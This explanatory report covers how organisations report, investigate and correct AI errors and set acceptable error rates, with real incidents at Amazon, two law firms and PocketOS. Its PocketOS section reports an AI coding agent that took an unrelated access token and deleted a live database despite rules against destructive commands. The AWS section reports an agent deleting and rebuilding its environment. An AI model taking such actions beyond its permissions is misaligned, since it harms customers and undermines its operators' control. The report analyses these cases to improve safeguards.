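Customers need a way to report errors too. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If someone reads the complaints, an insurer that deploys a model is therefore more likely than the model's vendor to hear about a bad answer.

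### Preserving the record and judging urgency

The first report can be short. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template in which the reporter describes what the system did, without speculating about why, and can mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports can add the rest. The employee might write that the chatbot told a customer on Thursday that her empty home was covered for seven weeks, and that the policy covers it for 30 days.

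The reporting team then saves the customer's question, the chatbot's exact answer and everything else the model received, including its standing instructions and any policy passages a search tool supplied. It also records the model version, the settings and what the system had permission to read or change, so that someone can reproduce the error. The team does this the same day, because the insurer might delete its logs after a month or the vendor might replace the model.

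Approvals belong in the record as well, because a transcript alone doesn't show which uses were approved. At the insurer, a manager had approved the chatbot in January for questions about payments and addresses. Customer service added questions about cover in March without asking anyone.

Complete logs contain a lot of personal information, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that protecting privacy can conflict with keeping enough detail to trace an incident. The insurer could give only the investigators access to the file and set a date for deleting it.

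Triage means deciding how urgent a report is and who should deal with it. The team asks how much harm the error could do, how many people it may have affected and whether it is still happening. They search the past month's transcripts and find that 210 customers asked about empty homes and 64 of them received the wrong answer. The near miss now looks much more serious, because some of the 64 may already be travelling. The insurer contacts all 64 and passes any new customer questions about empty homes to staff while it investigates.

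Reports from people can take longer to reach the right team. Chen and colleagues found that 90.7% of incidents raised by monitors went to the correct team the first time, while 14.3% of AI incidents reported by people needed reassignment. An automatic alert often identifies the failing service, but a customer knows only that the answer was wrong. Incidents with a troubleshooting guide were resolved faster, so the insurer could write a guide after its first few cases.

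### Finding the cause

"The model hallucinated" describes a symptom but doesn't identify what to fix. Chen and colleagues found that unexpected output could come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects or misuse.

The investigators run the customer's question 20 times with the same policy passages, and the chatbot gives the wrong answer 7 times. The clause about empty homes is missing from those passages. When the investigators add it and run the question another 20 times, every answer is correct. If the clause made no difference and the error rate were still 35%, 20 correct answers in a row would occur less than once in 5,000 tries. The model can evidently apply the clause when the passages include it.

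Next they ask why the clause was missing. In May, an engineer had split the policy documents into shorter passages to speed up the search. The tool still found the paragraph on burst pipes but no longer found the exclusion, which appears 30 pages later. Nobody had tested the chatbot after the change, and nobody had designed a test for questions about cover because the January approval did not include them.

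If the insurer investigated no further than the missing clause, it would fix this error, but the next untested change could cause another. Blaming the engineer would teach colleagues to keep quiet about mistakes.

### Choosing a correction

The insurer has five main kinds of correction available, and the cause should determine which it uses.

| Correction | When it suits the cause | Example at the insurer |
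| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the use | The model fails too often at a task where errors are costly | The chatbot stops answering questions about cover |
| Limit permissions | The system can do more than its task requires | The software team's agent loses the ability to delete live data |
| Add an automatic check | A program can recognise the error or its cause | The chatbot cannot answer a question about cover unless the search has found the exclusions |
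| Add human review | Recognising the error takes judgement, and people have time to look | An engineer approves each change to the system that pays claims |
| Train staff | People are misusing a tool that otherwise works | Handlers learn that the model cannot read scanned attachments |

The table lists the corrections roughly from strongest to weakest. Human review and training rank lower because they work only if somebody pays attention every time, whereas a chatbot that never discusses cover cannot give a wrong answer about it, however busy the staff are. Workplace safety uses a similar ordering, the hierarchy of controls, which puts removing a hazard first and protective equipment last. For language models, the ranking is based more on this reasoning than on experiments comparing the corrections.

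A stronger correction is not always better. If the chatbot stops answering questions about cover, employees will answer them, and they also make mistakes. The correction also has to match the cause. Limiting the chatbot's permissions would not have prevented this failure, because the chatbot misled the customer only through what it said.

Managers often start with the measures at the bottom of the table, extra checking and training, because they can order them by email the same afternoon, without a developer or a budget. Ending that use of the model means giving up the savings that justified the project and perhaps admitting that approving it was a mistake. Training also treats the failure as a lapse by staff, which shifts blame away from whoever chose the system.

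Microsoft's records give some indirect evidence that engineers favour quick fixes. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Engineers working to tight deadlines preferred faster methods, such as returning to an earlier version. That can be sensible during an outage, and engineers may have repaired some of the bugs later, since the figures describe how they restored the service. The study did not count human review or training as separate categories.

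Human review is the weaker choice when there is too much output to check or when errors are hard to see. Suppose 3,000 of the chatbot's monthly conversations concern cover. At three minutes each, checking them would take 150 hours a month, about one full-time job. If 2% of the answers were wrong and reviewers caught 70% of the errors, 18 wrong answers a month would still get through. The automatic check covers all 3,000 conversations, but it catches only the kinds of error its designers anticipated, so it would miss cases where the model received the right clause and misread it.

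Training would be nearly useless here because the people relying on the chatbot's answers are customers. It makes more sense when users cause the problem. Chen and colleagues attributed 14.1% of the serious incidents to customers using a service incorrectly, and engineers sometimes responded by advising customers to rewrite their prompts. Human review can also be a good temporary measure while developers build a stronger fix, as long as somebody sets a date to reconsider the review. Otherwise the review may become permanent and the fix may never happen.

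In 57.5% of the public incidents they studied, Mumtaz and colleagues found signs that an organisation had recalled, suspended or removed the system, typically after the harm had occurred.

The insurer chooses the automatic check and sends a conversation to an employee whenever the search fails to find the exclusions. It also now requires a new test before release for any change to the model, its instructions or its documents, and bars teams from adding a new type of question without approval. The first rule would have caught the May change, and the second would have prompted somebody to write a test for questions about cover.

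### Telling other teams and checking the result

A useful warning explains how the failure happened and how to test for it. The reporting team writes that the search tool can miss an exclusion that is far from the clause a customer asks about, and attaches five questions that reveal the problem. The claims team's summaries take their policy wording from the same tool, so the team checks 40 recent summaries and finds two that lack an exclusion. A message saying only that the chatbot had made a mistake about empty homes would probably have seemed irrelevant to the claims team.

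To test the correction, the insurer writes 50 questions whose answers depend on exclusions elsewhere in the policy. The old version gets 16 wrong (32%) and the corrected version gets none wrong. By the formula for a clean record, the corrected version's error rate on such questions could still be as high as 5.8%, but that is far below 32%. The team also tests ordinary questions to make sure the correction doesn't send too many customers to an employee.

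The number of reports is a poor measure of whether the correction worked. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rise in public incident reports may reflect a higher risk per use, more use, or a greater tendency to report. Public databases usually lack the count of total use needed to calculate a rate. The insurer knows how many conversations its chatbot holds, so it can correct for growth in use, but it cannot easily tell whether staff have become more willing to report. Reports might rise from four in June to nine in July simply because employees have heard that the last report led to a repair.

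Each month the insurer reads 300 randomly chosen conversations about cover, because a random sample doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report a problem. It reopens the case if the chatbot leaves out an exclusion again. It also keeps the 50 questions and runs them whenever the vendor replaces the model.

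## What rules did organisations adopt after failures, and what happened next?

The invented insurer tested its correction and kept checking it. Real organisations rarely publish that much about their failures, but court filings, leaked documents or an angry customer revealed the original rules and later changes at Amazon, two American law firms and a small software company. The results of those changes are much harder to find.

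### Amazon's cloud division

In mid-December 2025, a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending. GeekWire describes two accounts of the cause. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and that the outage was foreseeable.

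Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error, because somebody had misconfigured a role (the permissions that determine what a person or program may do). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon said it was entirely false that this outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later said it had happened elsewhere in the company.

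The two accounts of the December interruption can both be true, because an agent needs permission to delete an environment, and excessive permissions do no harm until a person or program uses them.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Before that, one person could presumably obtain access alone. The rule fits the cause Amazon named, since a colleague might notice that a role's permissions are too broad. It may help less with the cause the newspaper's sources described. If a colleague approves access once and the agent then works unattended, nobody sees a decision to delete something until it has taken effect.

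### Amazon's retail website

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents at Amazon's shop in one week in early March 2026, including a six-hour failure on March 5 that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider story based on internal documents, reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in that failure. It followed a change that somebody had deployed without the formal process for documenting and approving changes. On March 2, customers had seen wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. According to the same report, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, helped trigger that fault.

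The Financial Times then reported that senior engineers at Amazon would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers working on those systems would need two people to review each change, and would have to record the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called the measures temporary and promised more durable safeguards.

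Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company says it has fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both the report of the senior sign-off and Amazon's specific denial of it.

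However, according to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody removed that reference before the meeting. A manager may have wanted to hide the connection, or a colleague may have checked the draft and found it wrong.

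Much of the dispute depends on wording. An engineer who changes a system on an AI tool's advice has arguably made an AI-assisted change, even though the AI wrote no code. A rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviewers would apply to engineers using AI tools without being a rule about AI. The reported reset and Amazon's denial can therefore both be true. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, which prints a company statement, Amazon objects to claims about the role of AI and the senior sign-off, but not to the reset itself.

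The reset suits the March 5 outage fairly well. Amazon already had an approval process, but somebody deployed a change without using it. An automated system can block unapproved changes, whereas another memo telling engineers to follow the process would have added little. The reported senior sign-off fits the wiki incident less well. A senior engineer might have recognised the advice as out of date, but only if the junior engineer had described the change as AI-assisted. Correcting the wiki, or stopping the tool from reading old pages, would address the source of the bad advice.

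Limiting the reset to 335 systems also reduces the time reviewers spend on it. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every one of the insurer's 600 monthly software changes, they would need a combined 400 hours a month. If only 60 of those changes affected the system that pays claims, a rule limited to that system would take 40 hours.

The 90 days should have ended around mid-June 2026. Amazon does not seem to have published any results or said whether the temporary rules became permanent. Even a sharp fall in outages would be weak evidence that the rules worked, because companies tend to introduce new rules after an unusually bad week. A company that averages one serious outage a week, with each outage independent of the others, would have a week with four or more about once a year by chance. The following week would average one again, so a manager who introduced a rule after the bad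 week would probably see a large improvement even if the rule did nothing.

### Sullivan & Cromwell

On April 9, 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, representing liquidators tracing the assets of the Prince Group, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. Another firm in the case, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed that some of the motion's citations were wrong. In a letter to the court on April 18, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the errors included AI hallucinations, a term it used for invented cases, misquoted authorities and sources that do not exist.

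The firm attached corrections to 42 paragraphs, 21 of them in the motion and 21 in related documents. One changed the volume, page and year of a precedent, and another turned a supposed quotation from the same case into a paraphrase. The firm believed that people had made all the errors in the related documents and attributed some of those in the motion at least partly to manual error, so the corrections are not a count of hallucinations.

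Before the failure, the firm already had most of the rules that an organisation might adopt after one. Lawyers could not use generative AI until they had finished two training modules, and the firm tracked completion. It taught lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation from an AI program. The firm also had a separate procedure for reviewing legal citations, whatever their source. It told the court that its staff had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had then missed both the false citations and the ordinary mistakes.

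That account identifies the rules that failed but not why they failed. The people preparing an emergency motion may have run out of time. A reviewer may have checked the format of the citations without opening the cases, or each lawyer may have assumed that someone else had checked them. Each cause would need a different correction. More training, for example, would do little for a team that knew the rule but had no time to follow it.

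The letter announced no new rule. The firm had rechecked its other filings in the case and begun reviewing how the errors happened, and it was considering whether to strengthen its training and review. The case continued without much delay. Chief Judge Glenn granted the corrected motion on April 23 in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*, and the court recognised the liquidators' proceedings in June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026). These rulings were good for the clients, but they do not show whether the firm now checks its citations more reliably.

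*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that a database of similar incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, many of them from small firms and people representing themselves. Wider use and closer scrutiny may explain some of that growth. The mistake is harder to explain at a large firm with money for training and a second review than when a lawyer works alone.

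### Gordon Rees

Gordon Rees, another large American law firm, revised its AI rules repeatedly. Its first policy, from June 2023, banned AI programs that the IT department had not approved and required users to verify the output before it left the firm.

*Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025) describes how that policy failed. On July 29, 2025, a lawyer in the Atlanta office filed a motion with fabricated citations and quotations. The next day the firm, unaware of the motion, issued a revised policy that put more emphasis on verification. On August 26, after opponents had pointed out the false citations, the same lawyer filed two more documents with further errors, including an invented quotation she had reused and attributed to a different case. She also told the judge that nobody had used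 generative AI for the motion, which she later admitted was untrue. The firm's management learned of the problem only when the judge ordered the firm to explain itself two days later.

Gordon Rees (2025) told the court that the lawyer would have avoided the whole situation by following the AI policy. The lawyer accepted responsibility. She said she had taken the case for a close friend, had little experience of bankruptcy law and no time to learn it, and was going through serious personal difficulties. She normally checked her citations but had not done so for this motion. She did not consult the firm's bankruptcy specialists, and the firm had no formal policy on when a lawyer should pass a case to someone with the right expertise.

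In September, the firm adopted a rule that lawyers must check every brief in full before filing it. They must confirm that each case is still good law and that the citation reflects what the case decided. Each lawyer has to do this personally or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done it. The rule partly restates the 2023 policy, but that policy applied only to AI output and put the duty on the person who had used the program. The new rule applies no matter who wrote the draft or how, so it would cover the lawyer in the Alabama case, who said that somebody else had used AI and that she had only signed and filed the result.

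The rule does not address the shortage of time or expertise. The firm addressed both for this one lawyer by assigning a partner to every case she had been handling alone. It also listed about 2,700 documents she had prepared and had a partner check the citations in her court filings. This review found one more problem, in a Georgia case, and the court there already knew about it. The firm paid its opponents' legal fees of $55,721.20 in full.

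The judge reprimanded the lawyer in November 2025 but did not sanction the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps before and after the failure. He found one gap: the firm had no record of the lawyer acknowledging either version of its AI policy. According to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*, he ordered the firm to give its lawyers the opinion and the policies and verify that they received them. Such records show that people received a rule, which helps if ignorance was the problem, but Sullivan & Cromwell filed false citations even though it already tracked its lawyers' training.

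The legal news site Above the Law reports in *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) that a federal magistrate judge later admonished Gordon Rees over its citations in another case, on December 3, 2025. In February 2026, opponents in a third case accused the firm of inventing quotations and reversing the meaning of precedents. The same partner had worked on the December case. The article presents this as a sign that the new policy was either not working or not being followed.

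The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The order came after the September rule, but the faulty filing may have come before it. The February complaint was an opponent's accusation and did not directly allege AI use. Above the Law itself points out that lawyers stretched precedents long before ChatGPT.

Even a proven repeat would not show that the rule was useless. Suppose a firm makes 5,000 filings a year and somebody notices a false citation in 1 in 1,000 of them, or five a year. If a new rule halves that rate, the firm still has a 92% chance of at least one more case the next year. To judge the rule, the firm would have to check samples of filings from before and after it took effect.

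### PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered login details that did not match. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway, the company that hosted the data, a single command that deleted a storage volume in nine seconds.

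The next morning, a Saturday, rental businesses had customers at the counter whose bookings no longer existed. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Before the failure, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterwards, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession" received a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote it after the event, in answer to a question that invited an apology. The episode does show that putting a rule in an agent's instructions is not enough to ensure that the agent follows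 it.

Crane blames Cursor for failing to enforce its own safeguards, and Railway for three features of its service. Railway's API accepted the command without requiring confirmation. The token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses, could also delete live data. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab accepts some of this. He writes that the API treated the command like any other request with a valid token. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but PocketOS's token gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. He also writes that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Tom's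 Hardware (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Crane had announced the recovery by April 27.

Railway then made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Volumes deleted on its website already had this protection. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens. In his post, Crane announces no new rule for PocketOS's own use of agents, but he advises other customers to check what their tokens allow.

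A token that could only manage web addresses would have made the deletion command fail. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, but he does not mention limits on individual operations. If PocketOS needed to manage addresses for its live service, a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the live data. Crane therefore asks for tokens that customers can also limit by operation. Keeping the token where the agent could not read it would also have prevented the deletion.

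Prior review is less certain to have prevented the deletion. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it held live data. A hurried reviewer who shared the agent's assumption about staging might well have approved it, although a careful one would have asked why a routine task required deleting anything. Crane proposes requiring someone to type the volume's name before a deletion, which would give the reviewer the missing fact. The approval step would also have to be outside the agent, for instance in Railway's system, because an instruction to ask first is the kind of rule the agent had just broken.

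The 48-hour delay makes the mistake reversible but doesn't prevent it. The delay would have been enough here because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but it wouldn't help with an old archive that nobody opens until the following week.

### What each new rule depends on

One way to compare these changes is by what happens when a person in a hurry, or an agent, ignores the rule.

| Case | Before | Afterwards | If somebody ignores the rule |
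| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS cost tool | A role with too many permissions | Peer review for access to live systems | Depends on whether software enforces the review |
| Amazon's shop | An approval process that one change bypassed | Reportedly two reviewers, an approval tool and automated checks, for 90 days | The automated checks may still block the change |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Training, a duty to verify and a citation review | No new rule announced in its letter | A false citation can reach the court |
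| Gordon Rees | A duty to verify AI output | A duty to check every brief, and proof that lawyers received the policies | A false citation can reach the court |
| PocketOS | Instructions to the agent, and immediate deletion | A 48-hour delay, added by Railway | The customer can undo the deletion |

The law firms mostly relied on their lawyers' existing duties. The technology companies changed, or reportedly changed, what their systems would allow, a type of correction that ranks higher in the previous section. Part of the reason for the difference is that the technology companies had an easier problem. A computer can delay every deletion for two days without evaluating any of them, but somebody has to read a precedent to know whether it supports an argument.

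Law firms could still automate part of the check. Software could look up each citation in a legal database and hold a brief until somebody had dealt with the cases it couldn't find. That would catch invented cases, but not the kind of error alleged against Gordon Rees in February 2026, when opponents said the firm's brief cited a real case for the opposite of what the court had decided. A later section discusses how often human reviewers would notice such an error.

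Courts may also encourage firms to write rules without finding out whether they work. The Alabama judge considered whether Gordon Rees had acted reasonably, and gave it credit for the policies it had adopted before and after the failure. The firm had cited a July 2025 decision in which another Alabama judge released a different law firm in similar circumstances. That firm also had an AI policy, dating from 2023, and added a pre-filing check after the errors came to light. Reasonableness is a sensible test for whether to punish a firm for one lawyer's conduct, but a policy can satisfy it even if most lawyers ignore the policy.

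Disputes over the cause are harder to learn from, partly because the parties have interests in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, so blaming a misconfigured role protects its product. Railway wants people to connect agents to its platform, and Crane had chosen the tools and stored the token. Other companies can often prevent a similar failure without deciding whether it was a user error or an AI error. With the AWS cost tool, a narrower role would have stopped the deletion, and so would requiring a person to approve it.

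The cause of Amazon's retail outages is disputed. Closer review of AI-written code would be a reasonable response if such code caused them, but if the causes were an old wiki page and a bypassed approval process, it would slow engineers down without fixing either problem. A company that copied the reported senior sign-off would be adopting a rule that Amazon says it never introduced, to address a cause that Amazon denies. The insurer would do better to start with the one failure that Amazon itself describes, and find out which outdated documents the insurer's own AI tools can read.

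## How is an acceptable error rate chosen?

The invented insurer's claims team has to work out how many of its 12,000 monthly summaries may be wrong, because the board's statement of risk appetite doesn't include a number. The team has to define an error, grade the harm, estimate what an error costs, and find out how often handlers made the same mistakes before they had the model. It can then set a limit and decide what happens when the model exceeds it.

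### Defining and grading errors

The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. The scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations, and 31% contained at least one error confirmed in a strict review by AI models. When the researchers repeated the review on a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A hospital with a limit of 50% could therefore pass or fail the same scribes by changing the reviewer's instructions.

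The insurer defines an error as an omitted or misstated fact that would change what it pays. Before the insurer uses this definition, two handlers separately mark the same 50 summaries, and the team rewrites the definition wherever the handlers disagree.

The team also needs severity grades. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes five, from cosmetic errors to errors critical for safety, compliance or the law. The grade depends on how people will use the output, so a wrong date is moderate in a search index but critical if it determines a filing deadline. The insurer adapts the idea to its summaries.

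| Grade | Example in a claims summary | What the team does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmetic | A misspelled street name | Ignores it |
| Minor | A missing phone number, which the handler looks up | Counts it but sets no limit |
| Material | An overlooked receipt that changes the payment by about $150 | Includes it in the average loss |
| Serious | An overlooked exclusion that changes the payment by about $1,500 | Includes it in the average loss |
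| Severe | A missing warning that a customer has left a violent partner, so a letter showing her new address goes to him | Sets a separate cap |

### The break-even rule

The team next estimates *L*, the average loss from an error that nobody catches. Suppose 90% of the errors that change a payment are material and 10% are serious. Then *L* is 0.9 × $150 + 0.1 × $1,500, or $285. To check a summary, a handler reads the file as well, which takes six minutes and costs $4 in wages. This is the review cost, *c*. Suppose she catches 70% of the model's errors this way, so the detection rate, *d*, is 0.7. (A later section covers the evidence on detection rates.)

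If the model's error rate is *p*, an unchecked summary has an expected loss of *p*·*L*. A checked summary costs *c* plus the loss from the errors the handler misses, which is (1 − *d*)·*p*·*L*. Checking is cheaper when

*c* + (1 − *d*)·*p*·*L* < *p*·*L*, which simplifies to *p*·*d*·*L* > *c*

In other words, prior review pays when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost. The break-even error rate is

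*p*∗ = *c*/(*d*·*L*)

| Loss per uncaught error | Break-even error rate | Equivalent to one error in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 11.4% | 9 outputs |
| $285 (the claims summaries) | 2.0% | 50 outputs |
| $500 | 1.1% | 88 outputs |
| $50,000 | 0.011% | 8,750 outputs |

Checking all 12,000 summaries costs the insurer $48,000 a month. At an error rate of 3%, handlers would catch 252 errors and prevent losses of about $72,000, so the checks would be worth the money. At 1%, they would prevent losses of only about $24,000. If each error cost less than $5.71, checking would lose money even if every summary contained an error.

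W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control, proposed a similar rule for factories in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis* (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Deming's rule doesn't include a detection rate, so it effectively assumes that inspectors catch every defective part. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists another of his assumptions, that a defective part will make the finished product fail a later test. Claims summaries have no such test, and a wrong payment may never be discovered.

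### What the rule leaves out

The break-even rate is only the error rate at which checking pays for itself, so a rate below it may still be more than the insurer should accept. At an error rate just below 2%, the insurer would skip the checks and lose about $68,000 a month to some 240 errors.

The rule omits several factors that make checking less worthwhile. If a check delays a payment, and the insurer values that delay at $2, the check costs $6 in total and the break-even rate rises from 2.0% to 3.0%. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of the correct summaries, and each of those mistakes costs as much as one of the model's, that alone raises the break-even rate from 2.0% to 3.4%. The detection rate may also fall as errors become rare, because a handler who has found nothing wrong in 200 summaries will probably read the next one less carefully. With a detection rate of 0.4, the break-even rate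 would be 3.5%.

Other omissions make checking look worse than it is. The insurer may count only its own losses, although a customer who receives too little might miss a rent payment. The rule also treats errors as separate events. If the model misreads the same flood exclusion in 240 claims after a storm, the insurer could face a regulator's investigation and a group lawsuit, which the same number of unrelated errors would be unlikely to cause. Correlation can also weaken the check, because handlers who learned the policy from the same faulty training notes will tend to miss the same errors.

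*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a review's priority should also depend on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. For example, if a document never reached the claims file, a reviewer who reads the file won't discover what the summary lacks.

### Comparing the model with people

Human performance is perhaps the most natural standard for a model. To measure it, a senior handler at the insurer rereads 300 old files and finds that colleagues working without the model overlooked a relevant fact in 9 of them, or 3%. A model with a 2.5% error rate would do better than those colleagues but still exceed the break-even rate of 2%.

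The human error rate helps the insurer decide whether to use the model at all, and the break-even rate helps it decide whether to add a check. A handler who reads both the summary and the file would leave an uncaught error in 0.75% of summaries (30% of 2.5%), and that improvement is worth the extra $4.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that "human performance" could mean the average person's or the best person's. The right comparison also depends on the model's job. In the paper's example of skin cancer detection, a system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but a less accurate system may be good enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Many organisations have never measured how often their staff make errors, and people may underestimate the rate. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own comparison, which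 found hallucinations in 31% of its AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters.

The most serious problem with the human standard is that a model and a person with the same error rate can make very different errors. The insurer's 40 handlers each make their own mistakes, while a model may get the same clause wrong in every file. People may also be more likely to believe a model's mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) quotes a representative of pro bono organisations who complained that legal AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, argues that which errors people can tolerate, and in what circumstances, matters more than whether humans or machines make them. If a model misses the decisive moment in hours of police video, a lawyer may lose the case,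 and watching all the video to check would defeat the purpose of using the model.

A comparison of answers can also miss differences between services. Ian Murray, then the British minister for digital government, said that GOV.UK Chat, a government chatbot for questions about public services, was "much more accurate than the human context". Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* responds that the comparison should be between services. A chatbot can state a general rule correctly but leave out the exception that applies to the person asking. A helpline adviser might discover that exception by asking about the caller's circumstances, but a test that scores only the answers to fixed questions would not measure this.

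### A separate cap for severe harm

The insurer could also put a price on severe errors. Suppose it counted the disclosure of a customer's address to a violent partner as a $40,000 loss. The summaries save six minutes on each of 12,000 files a month, which is worth $48,000. On these figures alone, the insurer could justify using the model even if it caused one such disclosure every month.

Most boards would reject that conclusion. Money can't undo the harm, and the endangered customer receives none of the savings. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) therefore separates failures with a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund, from those that people can only rank by severity, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. Failures with a price go into the cost calculation. Each kind of severe failure gets a maximum probability, and a system has to stay within that limit before anyone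 compares savings.

The size of a potential loss can justify an absolute ban on letting a system act without review only if that loss is infinite. A critic raised this good objection to *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, which had originally claimed that no improvement in the error rate could justify unreviewed action where mistakes are serious enough. If one kind of mistake does 10,000 times as much harm as another, making it 10,000 times rarer gives the same expected loss. Even the loss from deleting data is finite and depends partly on the backups. The revised paper argues for a stricter threshold, but still requires final responsibility to rest with a person or a recorded override, however low the error rate.

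The objection applies to a ban but not to a cap. If the insurer allows at most one address disclosure per 100,000 summaries, it still accepts some risk, but it can't accept more just because the model saves more money.

Such a low cap is difficult to verify. By the rule of three, the insurer would need about 300,000 summaries without a disclosure, or 25 months of work, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the cap. The insurer would do better to have an ordinary program, rather than the model, copy the safety warning from the customer's record to the top of the handler's screen. Abbas and colleagues suggest a similar separation in customer support, where a model may draft an explanation of a refund but not issue the refund without another check.

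### Separate floors for each kind of quality

An average can hide a failure even when none of the errors is severe. Suppose the insurer scores two models from 0 to 1 on ten equally weighted qualities, one of which is whether the summary includes the relevant exclusions. The first model gets 0 on exclusions and 1 on the other nine qualities, for an average of 0.90. The second gets 0.85 on all ten. The first has the better average but is useless for deciding claims. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that any weighted average of two or more qualities can produce this kind of misleading ranking.

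In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) require a system to reach a minimum score on each quality as well as on the average. Their example is a model at Redo.io, a legal non-profit, that drafts reports on racial disparities in sentencing. A second model scored 30 reports on nine qualities, and the average was 0.92. But the reports scored only 0.74 for comparing statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data, so they would have failed a minimum of 0.80 on both. The team decided not to release the system yet.

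That result partly depends on who did the scoring. Three human experts gave the reports 0.76 for comparing methods, which also fails, but 0.96 for stating the limits of the data. The experts also agreed very little with one another. Komarla and Szymanski admit that they did not set any floors in advance, although their own method recommends doing so to stop teams from choosing a threshold to fit the results.

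Rare cases also need a minimum accuracy, because a model can have a low overall error rate and still get many of them wrong. *DelistBench* (2026) tested models that fill gaps in a database of corporate events, with software that accepts the answers it rates least likely to be wrong. The error rate on accepted records was 3.7% for one model and 2.5% for another, but most of those records were easy cases with no event to find. Where there was an event, between 44% and 71% of the accepted answers were wrong, depending on the model.

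The insurer could have the same problem. Suppose an exclusion applies to 5% of its claims, or 600 a month. A model that overlooked 30% of those exclusions would be wrong in only 1.5% of all summaries, within the 2% limit. But each overlooked exclusion costs the insurer about $1,500, which makes the break-even rate 0.4%. The insurer therefore adopts three limits.

| Measure | Limit | Action if the model exceeds it |
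| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries with a wrong or missing fact that changes the payment | 2% of all summaries | Handlers also read the whole file |
| Overlooked exclusions | 0.4% of claims where one applies | Handlers read the policy's exclusions before paying any claim |
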